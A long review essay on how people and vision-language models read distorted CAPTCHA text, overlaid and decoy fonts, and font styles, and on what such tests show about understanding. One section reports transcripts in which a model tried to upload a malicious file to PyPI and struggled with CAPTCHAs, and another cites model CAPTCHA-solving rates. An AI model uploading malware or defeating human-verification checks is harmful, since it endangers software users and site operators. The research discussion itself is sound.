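The designers also needed the text to be easy for people to read, but Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) warned in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* that genuine users were having more and more trouble. Bursztein and colleagues paid people to solve thousands of challenges from each of 13 designs and gave every image to three of them. On average, all three gave the same answer for 71% of images, ranging from 93% for the easiest design to 35% for the hardest, in which the Russian email service Mail.ru drew outlined characters over hundreds of other outlines.

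Agreement among three people is a stricter measure than accuracy. If people erred independently and never made the same mistake, 71% agreement would mean each was right about 89% of the time, and 35% agreement would mean about 70%. Paid workers may also be less careful than people who want an account. On eBay's challenges, the workers were right 93.0% of the time, while eBay's records for a week in 2009 show a 98.5% success rate over about 14 million challenges.

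Searles and colleagues tested people on three newer kinds of distorted text, one of them with moving characters. People took 9 to 15 seconds on average to solve each challenge. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 84% when capitalisation had to match, and from 73% to 93% when it did not. Much of the apparent difficulty came from the scoring rule, because a capital C and a small c differ mainly in size, and distortion makes size unreliable. Searles and colleagues also cite accuracies of over 99% for programs reading distorted text by 2014. The programs and people read different images, so their scores are not directly comparable. Even so, by 2023 there was little sign of distorted text that people could read and trained programs could not.

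### Picture puzzles and vision-language models

The puzzles that replaced distorted text require a visitor to act on a picture, such as by clicking on one object or turning an image upright. Researchers have tried them on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *Reasoning under Vision*, a November 2025 paper from Columbia University, used 1,839 puzzles of seven types. According to a ZDNet Korea article written partly by language models, commercial systems including Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged 15.7% when they answered immediately and did better when they reasoned step by step first. A multi-part system the researchers built averaged 83.9%.

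Step-by-step reasoning alone still left three kinds of error, which the researchers designed their own system to correct. Some chains of reasoning contradicted themselves, some misjudged the layout, treating a five-by-five grid as three-by-three, and others were right but led to a click in the wrong place.

A 2026 study by two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences also found that models could identify a target without being able to click on it accurately. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a puzzle in which the solver must click on the one ring with a gap. The models mostly failed, yet their written explanations were right. One correctly described its target as a cyan ring in the lower central area but could not give coordinates accurate enough to hit it. A tester who recorded only the clicks would have concluded that the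 model couldn't see the gap.

Another puzzle showed a grid of nine squares and asked which ones contained insects. The model Grok found the insects but misnumbered the squares, and once answered with square 10. Switching on its reasoning mode raised its score from near zero to almost perfect on the same picture. On ten puzzles that required turning an image to one of eight positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven right, while GPT-4o and Grok got one each, about what guessing would give. Ten puzzles are too few to rank the models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the low scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

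### A misreading in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published transcripts in which its model Claude Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious file to PyPI, a public index of Python software, and got stuck on CAPTCHAs. In the puzzle that Dellinger (2026) describes in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, the model had to pick out the shape that did not match the others, which required no reading. Dellinger still took the model's difficulty as proof that "those squiggly letters are hard for machines to read".

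The model kept going over the same images until the challenge expired. At one point it failed to recognise that the puzzle had opened in a new window, and it kept solving puzzles for half an hour after it had created the email address it needed. Colin Fraser, the data scientist who found the passages, estimated that about 95% of the transcript was spent on CAPTCHAs. Some of the trouble may have been visual, since the model could not decide which shape was the odd one out, but the rest came from difficulty keeping track of the browser and the task.

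One session isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and other accounts describe success. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a browser game made of such puzzles. Neither account is evidence about how well models read letters; that requires controlled tests with altered text.

### Limits of evidence from the web

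Designers chose their lettering for security, so they changed many things at once. Slashdot's challenge, for example, mixed filled and outlined letters, drew zigzag lines over them and added black dots. If a program failed, any of these features could have been the cause. Designers also kept whatever stopped the programs of the day, so the surviving challenges are a poor sample of the lettering people meet elsewhere.

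Much of the data is private, so outsiders cannot examine the millions of images on which Google trained its network or check how closely the test images resembled them. Websites also cannot be sure who is answering their challenges. The 98.5% success rate at eBay may include answers from programs. Searles and colleagues point out that attackers often pay people to solve challenges, so a correct answer submitted by an attacker may come from a human reader.

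The most serious limit of these challenges as a field test is that attackers could train on the same style they had to read. Chellapilla and Simard built a separate recogniser for each website's challenge, whereas people could move from one site to the next without retraining. To measure generalisation, a tester would have to train a program only on Yahoo's lettering and then try it, unchanged, on Google's.

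## Tests of vision-language models on text people can read

Unlike attackers on the web, testers usually show altered text to a vision-language model without training it further, which puts the model closer to the position of a person reading an unfamiliar font. The model has already learned from a huge range of images and writing, so a wrong answer may come from how it encodes the picture, from its expectations about words, or from how the question is worded.

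### From patches to words

Most of these vision-language models have the three parts described in *Position* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projection converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model produces the answer.

The encoder normally first cuts the image into small squares called patches. If each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, a 512 by 512 pixel image yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The encoder compares the patches with one another and produces vectors that describe each part of the image in relation to its surroundings. The language model receives these vectors with the user's question and writes its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the image, the question and the answer so far.

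Vision-language models can lose visual detail at several points. Some systems shrink large images, so a stroke three pixels wide on a scanned page may end up less than one pixel wide. Many encoders, including CLIP, were trained to match images to captions, which seldom mention the angle of a stroke or the gap between two lines. The projection may then discard more detail, or merge neighbouring patches to keep the list of vectors short. The language model may also give little weight to the detail that remains.

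### The language prior

A language model expects some words more than others, whatever the image shows. This language prior helps when a picture is unclear. An ideal reader would combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying them:

P(letter | image, context) ∝ P(image | letter) × P(letter | context)

Suppose that the fourth letter of "hou?e" is smudged, and that the smudge is three times as likely if the letter is a c as if it is an s. If the context favours s by 99 to 1, then s is still favoured by 33 to 1 overall. Reading the letter as s is right on a page about buildings but wrong if the text is a product code that reads HOUCE. People also use the rest of the word to identify an unclear letter, so relying on a prior is not a defect in itself. It is a problem when the prior is stronger than the evidence warrants, or when a tester takes a good guess from context as proof that the model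 recognised the letter by its shape.

Haraguchi (2026), in *Shape vs. Context*, measured the influences of shape and context separately, using the Japanese characters ソ (so) and ン (n), which differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. He trained a network on 364 fonts and used it to draw, in each of ten fonts, a series of 15 shapes that changes gradually from so to n. Thirty people judged the shapes one at a time, with no surrounding word. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each image ten times.

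People chose "n" more and more often along the series, and almost always at the last step. Gemini also chose "n" more often, but levelled off at a lower rate. GPT-5.1 moved towards "n" too, but shifted back towards "so" at the last step. Both models therefore made mistakes on a shape that people found clear.

Haraguchi then put a shape that people read as *n* about half the time into words. About 390 people each chose a reading of the whole word from a list. When shown the shape on its own, Gemini had answered *n* about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.1 had not answered *n* in any of ten attempts. In words that call for *n*, such as ワイン (wine), both models switched to *n*. Gemini did so almost every time, while people still occasionally answered *so*, which suggests that the word influenced Gemini more than it influenced people.

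The result for GPT-5.1 in words that call for so is harder to explain. The model had answered so every time from the shape alone, and the word also pointed to so, yet it now leaned slightly towards n. The formula above, which multiplies the evidence, cannot produce that result. The change of task may have affected the answers, since the model now had to pick a whole word instead of naming a character. When the word also contained an unmistakable so or n, GPT-5.1's answers in the so words no longer differed detectably from people's. The study covers one pair of characters and two models from 2025, and ten answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from ten independent readers. It does show that a model's score on whole words can conceal quite different behaviour on single letters.

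### Spliced idioms and overlaid words

In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered text so that its strokes stayed visible but its characters were no longer distinct. They printed 100 four-character Chinese idioms in a standard font, cut pairs of characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined mismatched parts into new shapes. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in half, printed the first four letters in red and the last four in green, and laid one half over the other. "Hardware", for example, became a red "hard" overlapping a green "ware".

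Ten native readers identified every item. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on complete idioms, at 5.2%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 5.0%. GPT-5 scored highest on the English words, at 20%. These results are from September 2025.

For the idioms, the researchers also calculated a similarity score: twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in the answer and the true idiom. A four-character answer with one correct character scores 2 × 1 / 8 = 25%. The best average similarity was 24.4%, from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that got no idiom completely right but seems to have recovered about one character in four. Two LLaVA models scored about 0.6%. They may hardly read Chinese at all, but the researchers would have needed to test them on clean idioms as a control to find out.

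The English words differed greatly in difficulty. None of the nine models read "hardware", "checksum" or "decoding" under either of the two prompts, but they read "keyboard" in ten of 18 attempts (55.6%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the strokes of the two halves collide. The language prior may also have helped, because "keyboard", "alphabet" and "computer" are easier to guess from a few letters than "dendrite" or "cortices". But this cannot fully explain the difference, since "hardware" is also a common word.

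The prompts make the scores hard to interpret. The researchers added "Answer with just the word, no explanation or thinking" to every English question, which discouraged models from working out the two halves in turn. The more detailed English prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused together", but they were actually overlaid in two colours. Models still did better with it than with the basic prompt, "What text do you see in this image?", probably because it also said that the answer was one English word of eight letters. Under the basic prompt, a model that correctly replied "hard ware" would presumably have been marked wrong, since the answer had to match exactly.

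GPT-4o, the two Gemini 1.5 models and the open models were already old, dating from 2024, and only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had come out in the preceding weeks. The human sample was also small. If ten people out of ten can read such text, as much as 26% of the population may still be unable to, at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The comparison still holds, because a few weaker readers could not close a gap between 100% and 20%.

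Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack structural knowledge of how characters divide and combine, and that making models larger may not fix this. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models can recognise the letters but fail to separate them, a weakness the commercial CAPTCHAs of 2004 exposed in earlier programs. Overlaid words offer a direct way to test which explanation is right, because a short program can delete everything green from the picture. If a model then reads the red "hard" easily, it originally failed because it couldn't separate the words.

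### Two texts in one picture

A year later, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) came close to that experiment with newer models. It used Decoy Font, a typeface that prints two letters in each position. Thin, sharp outlines form one letter and soft shading forms the other, so the outlines may spell SORRY ROBOT while the shading spells HAPPY HUMAN. The researchers made 300 such images, each with two phrases of equal length, and showed them at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64.

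They tested six models, two each from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, with two prompts. The general prompt asked for all the text in the image. The detailed prompt explained how the two layers were drawn and told the model to read the outlines first, then ignore them and look at the shading as if the image were blurred. The percentages below are the share of phrases transcribed without error, ignoring differences such as capitals and extra spaces.

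| Text and image size | People | Models, general prompt | Models, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlined, 512 × 512 | 99.7 | 80.3–98.7 | 94.0–99.7 |
| Shaded, 512 × 512 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 0.0–1.0 |
| Outlined, 64 × 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shaded, 64 × 64 | 98.7 | 93.7–100 | 95.0–100 |

In the large images, people read both texts, while the models read only the outlines. In the small images, people and models read only the shading. Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels across reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels to one, which removes thin lines (high spatial frequencies) but keeps gradual changes from light to dark (low spatial frequencies). All six models can evidently recognise low-frequency letters when nothing else is present, so an inability to recognise such letters does not explain their failure on the large images. The models seem to rely on fine detail whenever both are present,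 much as the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2018 relied more on surface texture than on outline.

İncidelen and colleagues did not show the models either layer alone, so it is possible that the models cannot read soft shading at 512 pixels even without the outlines. Letters that large and faint might be difficult because they spread over many patches.

A model can read some of the letters and still score near zero on whole phrases. The phrases average about 14 letters, so a model that got each letter right 70% of the time would transcribe only 0.7% of phrases perfectly. The researchers therefore also calculated how close each answer was to the true text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best average for the shaded text in the large images was 0.320, from Gemini 3.6 Flash with the detailed prompt. That is far below what a reader who got 70% of the letters right would score.

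Much of that similarity may be guesswork. Nobody can read the outlined text in the small images, yet GPT-5.6 Luna, given the detailed prompt, offered a second text for about 39% of them. Its average similarity to the invisible text was 0.130, or about 0.33 per text offered if missing answers scored zero. For the large images, it offered a second text about 80% of the time, and its average similarity to the shaded text was 0.269, or about 0.34 per text offered. On that estimate, its answers were no better when people could read the text than when they could not. The same calculation for Gemini 3.6 Flash gives 0.31 for the small images and 0.37 for the large ones, so it may have picked up a little real information from the shading. İncidelen and colleagues found that some outputs began with a few correct letters and continued with plausible ones, but most had no relation to the shaded text.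 The prompt told the models not to guess, but it also told them that a second text existed, and they could always use their language prior to produce one.

Unlike the models, people had no time limit and could squint or move back from the screen, which has much the same effect as shrinking the image. A model that can edit images could shrink the picture and read it at both sizes. Judging by the low-resolution scores, this would probably recover nearly all the shaded text. Asking a model to behave as if the image were blurred does not. The six models included light, inexpensive ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the scores may not represent the strongest systems of September 2026.

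### Retraining the vision encoder

Gao and colleagues found a related effect in 2025 with their Turing Eye Test. The test contains 150 images of detailed scenes whose large-scale arrangement forms a word, 150 strings of characters in three-dimensional perspective, 150 patterns of coloured dots like those in colour-blindness tests, and 40 shapes made by fusing several Chinese characters. Fifteen models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored zero on almost everything. Their scores barely changed when they had 32 attempts at each image and any success counted.

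Accuracy on the hidden words rose when the researchers reduced the image resolution. They take this as a sign that the models rely on rough meaning and neglect fine structure. The Decoy Font results suggest instead that the word was already present at a coarse scale and the fine detail of the scene masked it.

The researchers retrained one part of the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a time to find where the failure arises. The percentages are for a single attempt.

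| Part retrained | Hidden words | 3D characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Everything | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

Retraining the vision encoder alone produced nearly all of the gain, and nothing else helped. This is strong evidence that the original encoder did not provide the necessary information in a form the rest of the system could use. But the gains did not carry over to tasks in other visual styles. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of noise had the same limitation.

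Gao and colleagues use these results to argue that a system that encodes the image once and then reasons in language must fail on tasks that are hard to put into words. In their bound, the information lost before the language model runs is at most the encoding loss (the distance between an ideal representation of the image and the encoder's output) plus the projection loss (the information that cannot be recovered after the projection). The error in the answer is at most a constant times that sum.

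Like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this is only an upper limit. An error is unavoidable only if two images with different correct answers reach the language model as exactly the same vectors, because it must then give the same answer to both. The researchers assume that the projection moves visually different images with the same meaning close together, but a later stage can learn to tell slightly different vectors apart.

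Their own retraining experiment is also evidence against the stronger claim. They changed only the encoder and kept the old projection and language model, and the system still identified 86.7% of the hidden words. The route from image to language can therefore carry the information if the encoder puts it in a suitable form. It is still an open question how to train an encoder that does this for styles not in the training data.

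The paper rejects the idea that larger models will solve the problem, because Qwen2.5-VL scored zero with both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. But a test that both models fail completely cannot detect gradual improvement, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Giving the models three worked examples also made almost no difference. The largest change in single-attempt scores was Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 2.5% to 7.5% on the fused characters, or from one correct image to three.

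### Reading a text and naming its font

A model can also read text perfectly but be unable to identify its font. For *Texture or Semantics?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) printed ten sentences in each of 15 fonts, including Arial, Times New Roman and the script font Lobster, and asked 13 models to name the font. In March 2025 the best score was 31.3%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 24.7% when it had to name the font unaided and 66.7% when it could choose from a list of the 15, so part of its difficulty was producing the right name.

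In a second test, the printed text was the name of a font. Each of the 15 names appeared in each of the 15 fonts, making 225 images. A model that always answers with the printed name is right only for the 15 images in which the name matches the font, so it scores 6.67%. Seven of the nine open models scored exactly 6.67% when they chose from the list, because they read the words and answered with them. GPT-4o reached 27.1%. Sample letters raised the scores of the six models that received them by less than four points.

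Such failures are weak evidence about how well a model reads. A reader has to treat a plain A and a leafy A as the same letter, and the more completely a system discards the difference, the better it will cope with new fonts. To identify a font, a system has to keep that difference and ignore which letter it is looking at. People can do either without the other. Someone who knows no Greek can often see that two Greek signs are in the same font, and most fluent readers of English could not say whether a page is in Arial or Helvetica. Naming a font also requires knowing font names, which people learn by working with type and models learn from labelled examples. Human readers do keep some information about style, as the experiments on font tuning show, but they use it to read the next letter and may never be able to report it.

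In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 250 images with 26 fonts in four scripts. They asked four multiple-choice questions about each image, on the font and its size, colour and style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic). Guessing would score 25%. Of the 15 models tested in March 2026, all but two identified the colour at least 89% of the time. The best scores were 80.8% for font and 33.6% for style, both from Gemini 3 Flash. Models answered "regular" for 67 to 80% of the images, whatever the true style.

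The question about font size is perhaps unfair, because point size depends on how many pixels the designer assigned to an inch, which a picture does not show. But readers notice bold and italic on any printed page, and these styles often carry emphasis, so a system that transcribes every word and overlooks them has lost part of the text.

Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the training data. Accuracy was about the same on easy and hard questions, which they take to mean that the models were guessing, not just seeing poorly. They say Gemini 3 Flash is an exception whose scores vary with difficulty, but it got 65.9% of the easy questions and 67.1% of the hard ones right. Its scores varied as little as the other models' did, though it was clearly not guessing. The division into easy and hard may not match what is difficult for the models.

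Their retraining experiment is more informative. With 3,000 artificial examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 44.4% to 66.4% on size, and the similar Qwen3-VL-8B from 36.8% to 52.8% on font. Style improved by at most 1.6 points. The researchers infer that patch-based encoders cannot easily compare a stroke's thickness with what is normal for its font, and that these encoders may need a new design. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The researchers altered only small add-ons to certain attention layers. Judging by their names, these layers seem to belong to the language model. If so, the vision encoder did not change, and Gao and colleagues had found that retraining the language model alone achieves almost nothing on such tasks.

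The models of 2026 show no clear advance in naming fonts. Zhou and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' test with a list of possible answers. Over both sets of images, Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 22.9% and GPT-5.2 20.8%. GPT-4o's two scores from 2025 combine to 42.9% over the same 375 images. Differences in the prompts could explain GPT-4o's small lead over Gemini, but are unlikely to explain its much larger lead over GPT-5.2. The retrained models still answered with the font name printed in the image whenever it conflicted with the font used.

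### Reasoning, image tools and newer models

Models that write out intermediate steps before answering have made large gains in mathematics, so testers have tried the same method on pictures. It had mixed effects on identifying fonts, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 24.7% to 30.7% when the model had to supply the name but lowering it from 66.7% to 46.7% when it chose from a list. The steps in the detailed Decoy Font prompt mostly led to more invented text.

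*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles of the kind found in books for young children, such as mazes, folded shapes and spot-the-difference pictures. The version of the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B that reasons before answering scored 22.2%, and the version that does not scored 19.5%. The researchers' explanation is that a model has to describe a shape in words before it can reason about it, and the description omits details needed to solve the puzzle. In one example, a model looking for the missing piece of a pattern compared "shoulders" and "necks" at length and chose the wrong piece, whereas a person would see which outline fits.

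BabyVision offers little direct evidence about reading, because Chen and colleagues discarded images that depend heavily on text. One group of puzzles, "Recognize Numbers and Letters", involves characters, but the researchers class it with puzzles about following lines. Adults got 97.8% of it right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best commercial model, got 56.5%, and GPT-5.2 got 43.5%. These scores are consistent with a set of only 23 images, in which case each image is worth more than four percentage points. As with overlaid words, the letters are probably familiar to the models, and the hard part is picking them out.

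Image tools are a more promising remedy because they let a model crop, enlarge, shrink or recolour a picture and look at it again, but they don't guarantee a correct answer. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (6 November 2026), models used program code and inspection tools to answer 161 questions about scientific images. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT. Because the questions are about scientific evidence, a wrong answer may come from poor knowledge as easily as from poor vision. A test of altered text with and without such tools would be more relevant, and would cost little to run on the Decoy Font images.

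Scores on the general visual puzzles have risen quickly. In January 2026 the best model on BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. By June, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% and described it as within 10% of the leader, which means the leader scored at most about 79%. The gap between the best model and adults had therefore shrunk from 44 points to between 15 and 26 in five months. However, the site compared only four models, and it is unclear whether the newer ones used image tools.

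The gap between people and models in reading text depends on how the letters have been altered. *Perceptual Gaps* (April 2026), a study of possible new CAPTCHAs, reports that leading models now have little trouble reading ordinary distorted text. Artistic lettering was still harder in 2026. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues, the best vision-language model misread almost twice as many WordArt words as their specialised recogniser. In September 2026, models matched people on each layer of the Decoy Font images at the size that suited that layer, but not on the shaded layer at full size.

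No one seems to have rerun the tests with spliced idioms and overlaid words, or the Turing Eye Test, on the leading models of late 2026. The near-zero scores from 2025 are poor evidence about systems more than a year newer. A rerun would have to use new images, since the originals may be in the training data. It should also drop the instruction not to think, describe the overlay correctly, and report results with image tools separately.

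## What passing or failing shows about understanding

Even a clean rerun of those tests would not settle whether a model understands letters, because people who debate the question use "understand" in at least three ways.

### Three senses of understanding a letter

In the most practical sense, someone understands the letter A if they can use the category flexibly, for example by reading A's in new fonts, noticing when an A is turning into an H, and drawing an A to match the other letters in a font. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the term "functional understanding" for abilities of this general kind. According to the paper, current models have a good deal of it in limited domains, but they lack human-like, experiential understanding because they have no body, do not keep learning while in use, and do not have the right kind of stable internal state.

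Other writers use "understanding" to refer to how a reader represents the letter. Hofstadter wrote in 1982 that behind each instance of A "there lurks a concept". A system would understand A in this sense if it had an internal description of the letter's parts and their relations, and used that description to identify new shapes.

Understanding letters can also mean knowing what they are for. A reader knows that letters stand for sounds, that people arrange them into words, and that words are about things. *Language writ large* makes the corresponding objection that language models lack sensorimotor grounding, the connection through the senses and action between a word and what it refers to. Whether meaning requires this connection is disputed. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes experiments in which language models learned to caption images with no change to their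 internal representations. This suggests that training on text had already given them something that corresponds to the visible world.

A recognition test measures part of the first ability, flexible use. It shows whether a system labels new shapes correctly, but not whether the system could draw an A or say what is odd about one. It gives only indirect evidence of internal structure, since very different representations can produce the same labels. It gives no evidence about purpose. A typesetter who knows no Greek could learn to sort Greek type perfectly without knowing what sound any letter stands for. A blind person who reads Braille knows what letters are for but would fail a test of printed ones.

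### The argument from failure

The argument that a failed test shows a lack of understanding has two premises:

1. Anyone who has the concept of A can read this new letterform as an A.
2. The system cannot read it as an A.

Suppose that any system with the concept of a letter can read that letter in an unfamiliar font, and that a particular system cannot. It follows that the system lacks the concept. The logic is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises. The evidence for the first premise comes entirely from people, and a test supports the second only if failing to read the letter once shows that the system cannot read it.

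Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017) give the best reasons for taking such failures seriously in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They contrast recognising patterns with building a model that explains what one sees, and argue that failure after a small change matters because it shows what kind of thing the system has learned. A person who has seen one unfamiliar character can use the same knowledge for all the tasks of the Omniglot challenge, not only classification. Similarly, a person who has learned the video game Frostbite can switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. A well-known network would need a lot of retraining to do this, even though it had practised each game for about 924 hours, compared with two hours for the human player.

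Melanie Mitchell, a complexity scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, made the argument more precise by testing many variations on one idea. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), she, Moskvichev and Odouard wrote groups of visual puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. A system that solves one puzzle in a group but fails its neighbours has probably learned something narrower than the concept. *Understanding Is a Process* (2022) likewise recommends a series of tests that probe successes and failures in different dimensions. For letters, this would mean testing dozens of A's without bars, in thick and thin strokes, with pointed and rounded tops. A consistent pattern of errors would be much better evidence than one misread A.

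### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who knows English grammar may still garble a sentence when tired. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machine vision and warns against inferring a lack of competence from a poor score alone. He recommends testing machines under human limits, testing people under machine limits, and, where neither is possible, giving each a task that suits it.

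Firestone's work with Zhenglong Zhou tested people under the same limit as machines. Networks confidently assign ordinary labels to certain patterns that look meaningless to people, and many researchers took this as proof that machine vision is quite different from human vision. But a network can only give labels from a fixed list, while people could say that they saw nothing. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the networks' labels, the participants tended to pick the same label as the network.

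The models that could read the shaded Decoy Font text only after the image was shrunk already had the letter categories, so this was also a failure of performance.

However, a system's defender could blame any failure on performance. This is convincing only if they name the obstacle, remove it and find that the errors disappear. If a model still misreads barless A's when they are large, clean and well separated, its grasp of the category is probably at fault.

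The first premise also needs a limit. People fail on letterforms far from their experience, as fluent readers did with the gridfont Bowtie, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of A. People can read an A made of leaves without having seen leafy letters, but they have seen plenty of leaves and thousands of other A's. A recogniser trained on 50 text fonts has been given no leaves and far fewer A's, so the leafy A is further from its training data than from people's experience.

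Failing a test is stronger evidence that a system lacks a category when a system with that category would rarely fail. Suppose a system without the category would fail 90% of the time, and one with it would fail 30% of the time because the letters overlap. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system lacks the category by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If separating the letters lowers the 30% to 5%, a failure multiplies the odds by 18.

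### The argument from success

Taking a pass as proof of understanding assumes three things: the letterform was new to the system, the system read it correctly, and only a system that had grasped the letter's category could have done so. Testers can directly observe only the second.

The training data may have contained a near duplicate of the letterform, as it did for some of CLIP's test sketches. Suppose a system with the category passes a test 80% of the time, and one without it passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system has the category by 8. If overlap with the training data lets a system without the category pass half the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.6.

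A model may also reach the right answer another way, such as by guessing from the rest of the word. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked for this by asking models to solve ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule they had found. When the puzzles were given as text, some correct answers relied on unintended rules about surface features. When they were given as pictures, models sometimes stated the intended rule but failed to apply it. Scores alone therefore overestimated the models on text and underestimated them on pictures. However, a model may not have used the rule it stated, so this is still evidence from behaviour.

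### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of producing the right answers in the wrong way. In his thought experiment, programmers write out every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types its next line. The machine could hold any conversation of that length as well as a person, but the programmers did all the thinking beforehand, and Block judged it no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

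A look-up table for letters would list every pattern of dots on a 20 by 20 grid and the letter, if any, that people see in each. The table would already include every letterform the grid can show, so no test on that grid could distinguish it from a perfect reader. It would pass every test of flexible use with no representation of an A's structure.

The table would have about 10¹²⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's point needs only a machine that could exist in principle, but the table's size affects what a tester may infer about real machines. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that because such a table could not physically exist, a machine that keeps passing open-ended tests must be using a method that takes less storage. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each can hold about 40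 million uncompressed patterns of 400 dots with their labels. If it correctly reads letterforms chosen at random from a far larger set, it cannot be relying on a stored list of them.

However, a more efficient method need not involve a concept. Fogarty's program, for example, only picked the nearest match among its stored images. Many real systems probably use something between a list of examples and a structured account of the letter.

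### Evidence from inside a system

Researchers can examine a network's internal units to find out how far it relies on general roles, such as Hofstadter's crossbar, and how far on stored examples. Suppose they find a group of units that become active whenever a letter has a crossbar. The network may not use these units to read, because it can carry information that has no effect on its answers. To find out, the researchers would have to switch the units off. If the network then misreads A, e, f and t in many fonts, including held-out ones, but still reads O and v, it probably relies on something like the crossbar role. If switching off a group makes the network misread only the A of one font, that group works more like a stored example.

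*Symbols and grounding in large language models* gives similar weight to the structure of internal representations and the causal connections between them. *Interrogating artificial agency* likewise argues that judging whether AI systems are agents requires considering their architecture and behaviour together.

This kind of evidence from inside a system could rule out a look-up table, and it would be directly relevant to whether the system represents a letter's structure. It could not yet show that a network has the same concept of a letter as a person does, because experiments on readers have not settled whether people use features, roles or something else.

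### The dispute over moving standards

When a machine passes a test, critics of AI often ask for a harder one. The biologist Dawkins (2026), in *Is AI the next phase of evolution?*, calls this "a hasty scramble to move the goalposts". In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, in which a judge questions a person and a machine by text, Turing suggested asking the machine for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Claude wrote Dawkins one in a couple of seconds, then wrote versions in Scots and Gaelic. Dawkins is writing about consciousness and Turing asked about thinking, but the same complaint can be made about tests of understanding.

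Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that three suitably prompted systems passed at least 50% of the time, so participants were no better than chance at telling the machine from the person. They claim only that the systems can imitate people in short interactions, and they say the result raises questions about how well the test measures intelligence. These interactions fall short of the prolonged and searching interrogation that Dawkins thinks should convince us. Rapaport (2026) defends Turing on different grounds, arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent.

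Dawkins's charge is fair against anyone who once said that passing the test would be enough, but not against those who regarded the test only as a minimum. They can consistently hold that a machine must be able to read new fonts to have the category, but may still lack the category even if it can read them.

When a machine passes a test, the usual reply that the test was weaker than supposed should be accepted only with independent evidence of how the machine passed. Such evidence existed for distorted-text CAPTCHAs, because the programs that beat them had trained on the same style of lettering. If a machine's passing were enough evidence against a test, the same objection would rule out every possible test. If a model matched people on every kind of lettering, anyone who accepts the remark attributed to Hofstadter about letterforms and full-scale AI would have to either credit the model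 with full-scale AI or give up the remark.

Another response is to stop using human ability as the measure. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace people. Dropping the human measure could work for many tasks, but not entirely for letters, because only human readers can decide what counts as an A.

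### Chollet's measure of efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill instead of how much skill it has. His reason was that developers can buy any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, so a high score alone is no sign of intelligence. Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula is

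intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

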